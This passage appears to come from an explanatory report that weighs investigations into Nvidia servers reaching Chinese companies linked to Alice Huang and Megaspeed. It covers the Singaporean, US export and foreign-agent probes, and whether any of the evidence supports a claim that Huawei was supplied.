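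They traced nearly 400 servers to three companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province that have ties to Alice Huang and her family. Most of the servers held Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, and 28 held Blackwell processors. Of these chips, the US now allows only the H200 to be exported to China. President Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, but many of the filings predate that, so the H200s in them had presumably reached China while the ban was in force.

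Wuhu Century Longteng, which Kang Wei chaired until 2024, was one of the companies that received H100 and H200 servers. It also appears in Reuters' records, so the two investigations probably counted some of the same machines, and adding their counts of 764 and 400 would overstate the total.

The serial numbers are strong evidence of what was in the servers, but not of who brought the machines into China or who ran calculations on them. Kang Wei's position does not show that Alice Huang arranged any purchase. Super Micro said it did not do business with the companies linked to her and her family, which could be true if those companies bought through middlemen. Gigabyte asked to see the records and said it was looking into the matter. Nvidia did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. On 30 November, just before publication, it announced that overseas buyers would have to use software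 that reports where its chips are.

Bloomberg's investigation, reported on 13 November and picked up by Deccan Chronicle, concerned Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) relays that Aperia bought Dell servers containing H800 chips, and that Chinese government filings later linked those servers to Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing. The news agency AFP says Alice Huang founded Longteng.

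Bloomberg could not determine how Longteng got the servers from Aperia, or whether Alice Huang was involved. Having founded Longteng does not make her responsible for everything it later acquired. Whether the H800s needed a licence depends on the date of the transfer, which nobody has reported.

### Singapore's investigation

Singapore has published the most detailed official account of Alice Huang's conduct. In February 2025 its police and customs service began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Companies had exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone to an undeclared destination. Singapore does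 not enforce other countries' export controls, so the suspected offence was lying to people in Singapore, not breaking American chip rules.

On 24 June 2025, American officials inspected Megaspeed with Alice Huang present. Police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport. They were investigating her as Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers. She was not under investigation for espionage. In February 2026 police concluded that there was insufficient evidence that she had committed any offence relating to the declarations.

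They also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. Police issued a stern warning, which is not a conviction, and Singapore barred her from returning. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day. Stan (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from Singapore and Taiwan after Nvidia scandal*, reports that Taiwan has also barred her.

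The ministry described Alice Huang as a key controller, although company records had shown her shares passing to someone else by November 2023. If the ministry is right, a register can understate her influence over a business as well as overstate it. This is relevant to Tesari's findings because she may have had more say at Shanghai Hexi than any shareholding there would suggest. That is only a possibility, since the police were examining Megaspeed, not Shanghai Hexi.

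The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. Police also say that Super Micro's cooperation has been limited and that they have struggled to get information about the company. They asked the American authorities for help in July 2025 and several times from September, with little result. Super Micro told The New York Times in December 2026 that it was working closely with authorities.

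Singapore and the newspaper's sources disagree about when Singapore learned of American suspicions. The ministry says Singapore first learned of any US interest in Megaspeed with the June 2025 inspection. Three people familiar with the earlier inspection in Malaysia told The New York Times that American officials had told Singapore and Malaysia of their concerns after that visit, in September 2024. Malaysia has since opened its own investigation into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary diverted advanced AI chips overseas, according to AFP.

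The ministry's statement does not mention Huawei. It also gives no final destination for the servers, which the police were still trying to establish.

### The American export investigation

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring chip shipments. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and its agents interviewed Alice Huang during the June inspection in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead in what is now a criminal investigation. In a joint statement, the two departments promised to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether there was any. They did not give a number of chips or mention Huawei.

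The departments said they were responding partly to inaccurate press reports. A week earlier, The New York Times had reported that the Commerce investigation stopped suddenly in late 2025, according to Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). YAC News describes the sequence in more detail. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Some weeks later, investigators were instructed to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler and separately ordered not to name Megaspeed in communications outside the department. In August 2025, Teter emailed the agents to say that Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them. The Justice Department later asked BIS to pause its work, and then took over.

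The order of events does not show that Teter's call caused the restriction, or that the restriction changed any decision. The Commerce Department has not said who issued the instruction. A department official said Kessler had told the agents to handle the case by the book and had not directed them to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia said Teter called to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments.

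If the restriction slowed the investigators, the lack of charges by late 2026 would be weaker evidence that Megaspeed did nothing wrong, though it would not be strong evidence of guilt either.

On 23 November 2026, hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) gives the official reason as a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips and servers to unauthorised uses or users. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security will normally refuse licences to supply any of the seven, which in practice keeps American chips from Megaspeed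 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*).

The rule does not say that any diversion had happened or name any unauthorised user. Its wording would cover a company that had not yet diverted anything.

The list also includes Speedmatrix; Swiftdata, which AsiaOne named as the buyer of Alice Huang's shares; and Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Reuters identified as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal avenue to protect its rights. Apex's inclusion is consistent with the Financial Times' account of Alibaba as Megaspeed's main customer, though the rule does not explain how the companies are related.

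Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the listing that the country was still investigating and did not want companies to use it to get round American controls. Megaspeed had already denied breaking any law in a statement to the Associated Press on 15 November, as 黃 (2026) reports in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*.

### Testimony and the foreign-agent investigation

Members of Congress have focused on what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed. Teter told them that US authorities first asked for records on Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia therefore had some warning of official interest about half a year before it blocked Megaspeed, which continued to receive shipments during that time. The request did not establish that Megaspeed was diverting chips, but it would normally prompt a seller to ask more questions.

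Teter and Jensen Huang gave House leaders different accounts of the block. Jensen Huang said on 1 December that he had learned of it "quite a bit later". According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026), Teter testified under oath the next day that he had told Jensen Huang "right away" and that Jensen Huang had accepted the decision. One of them may misremember. The disagreement affects how much weight to give Jensen Huang's assurance that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. If he was not following what his company had decided about Megaspeed, he probably had limited knowledge of where its servers went.

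He also appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. No known account of that hearing connects Alice Huang's companies with Huawei.

CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* (2026) reported on 6 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Justice Department was investigating whether Alice Huang had acted for a foreign government. The sources said the investigation was separate from the one into export controls. The FBI is considering two laws. The Foreign Agents Registration Act generally requires people who act for foreign interests in the United States to register, and Section 951 of the federal criminal code forbids acting there as a foreign government's agent without notifying the authorities.

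Neither offence requires any chips to have moved, so a charge under either law would leave the claim about Huawei where it was.

Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang, and China's foreign ministry calls the claim that she was a foreign agent "baseless", according to Stanciuc's *Alice Huang under DOJ foreign-agent investigation, CBS reports* (2026). Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, spoke of "ongoing FBI investigations" involving her, which gives CBS's report some on-the-record support. Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said prosecutors had no evidence to charge Jensen Huang or anyone else at Nvidia.

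### Whether any of this supports the claim about Huawei

Huawei does not appear as a buyer, customer or user in any of the findings described here. The timing also fits poorly, because most of this evidence is later than the supply of Nvidia computing power, which CNBC reportedly placed around December 2023.

| Evidence | Date of the equipment or dealings | Chinese customer or recipient |
|---|---|---|
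| The New York Times on Megaspeed's imports | June 2024 to June 2025 | Chinese clients, not named |
| Financial Times on Megaspeed's customers | 2024 and early 2025 | Alibaba |
| Reuters on financed servers | May 2024 to April 2026 | Century Litong and Wuhu Century Longteng as holders, no users named |
| New York Times serial numbers | H200 and Blackwell servers from 2024 or later, H100s possibly earlier | Wuhu Century Longteng and others as holders, no users named |
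| Bloomberg on Aperia's servers | H800s, on sale from 2023, with no known date of transfer | Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing |

The servers that Speedmatrix imported arrived six months after the alleged supply to Huawei had taken place, so they cannot have been part of it. Neither can the H200 and Blackwell machines, which Nvidia was not yet shipping in 2023. Only the H800s that Aperia bought and some of the H100s could be old enough, and nobody has reported that Huawei used either.

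Huawei's absence from the financing records is weak evidence that it was not involved. A lender needs to identify the borrower and the equipment securing the loan, but not the borrower's customers. The central-bank filings could look the same even if Century Litong had rented all its servers to Huawei Cloud. The government statements are also weak evidence, because investigators rarely publicly name suspected end users while a case is open.

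Huawei's absence from the reporting on Megaspeed's customers is stronger evidence that it was not one of them. People who knew the business named Alibaba as a customer to the Financial Times. Huawei would have been a bigger story because it is so politically sensitive, so sources who knew it was a customer had reason to mention it, though Megaspeed would also have had good reason to hide it.

The investigations support the wider claim that advanced Nvidia chips reached Chinese companies with ties to Alice Huang and her family, some of them apparently in breach of US controls. The best evidence is the serial numbers, which do not depend on Tesari or on anonymous officials. However, they do not show who moved the servers or whether Alice Huang knew.

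At most, these findings make the narrower claim plausible. Companies linked to Alice Huang had Nvidia servers in China, and Megaspeed's main customer was reportedly a large Chinese cloud company. An arrangement with Huawei would have been the same kind of business, but Huawei was on the Entity List, and the arrangement would have predated nearly all the equipment that investigators have traced.
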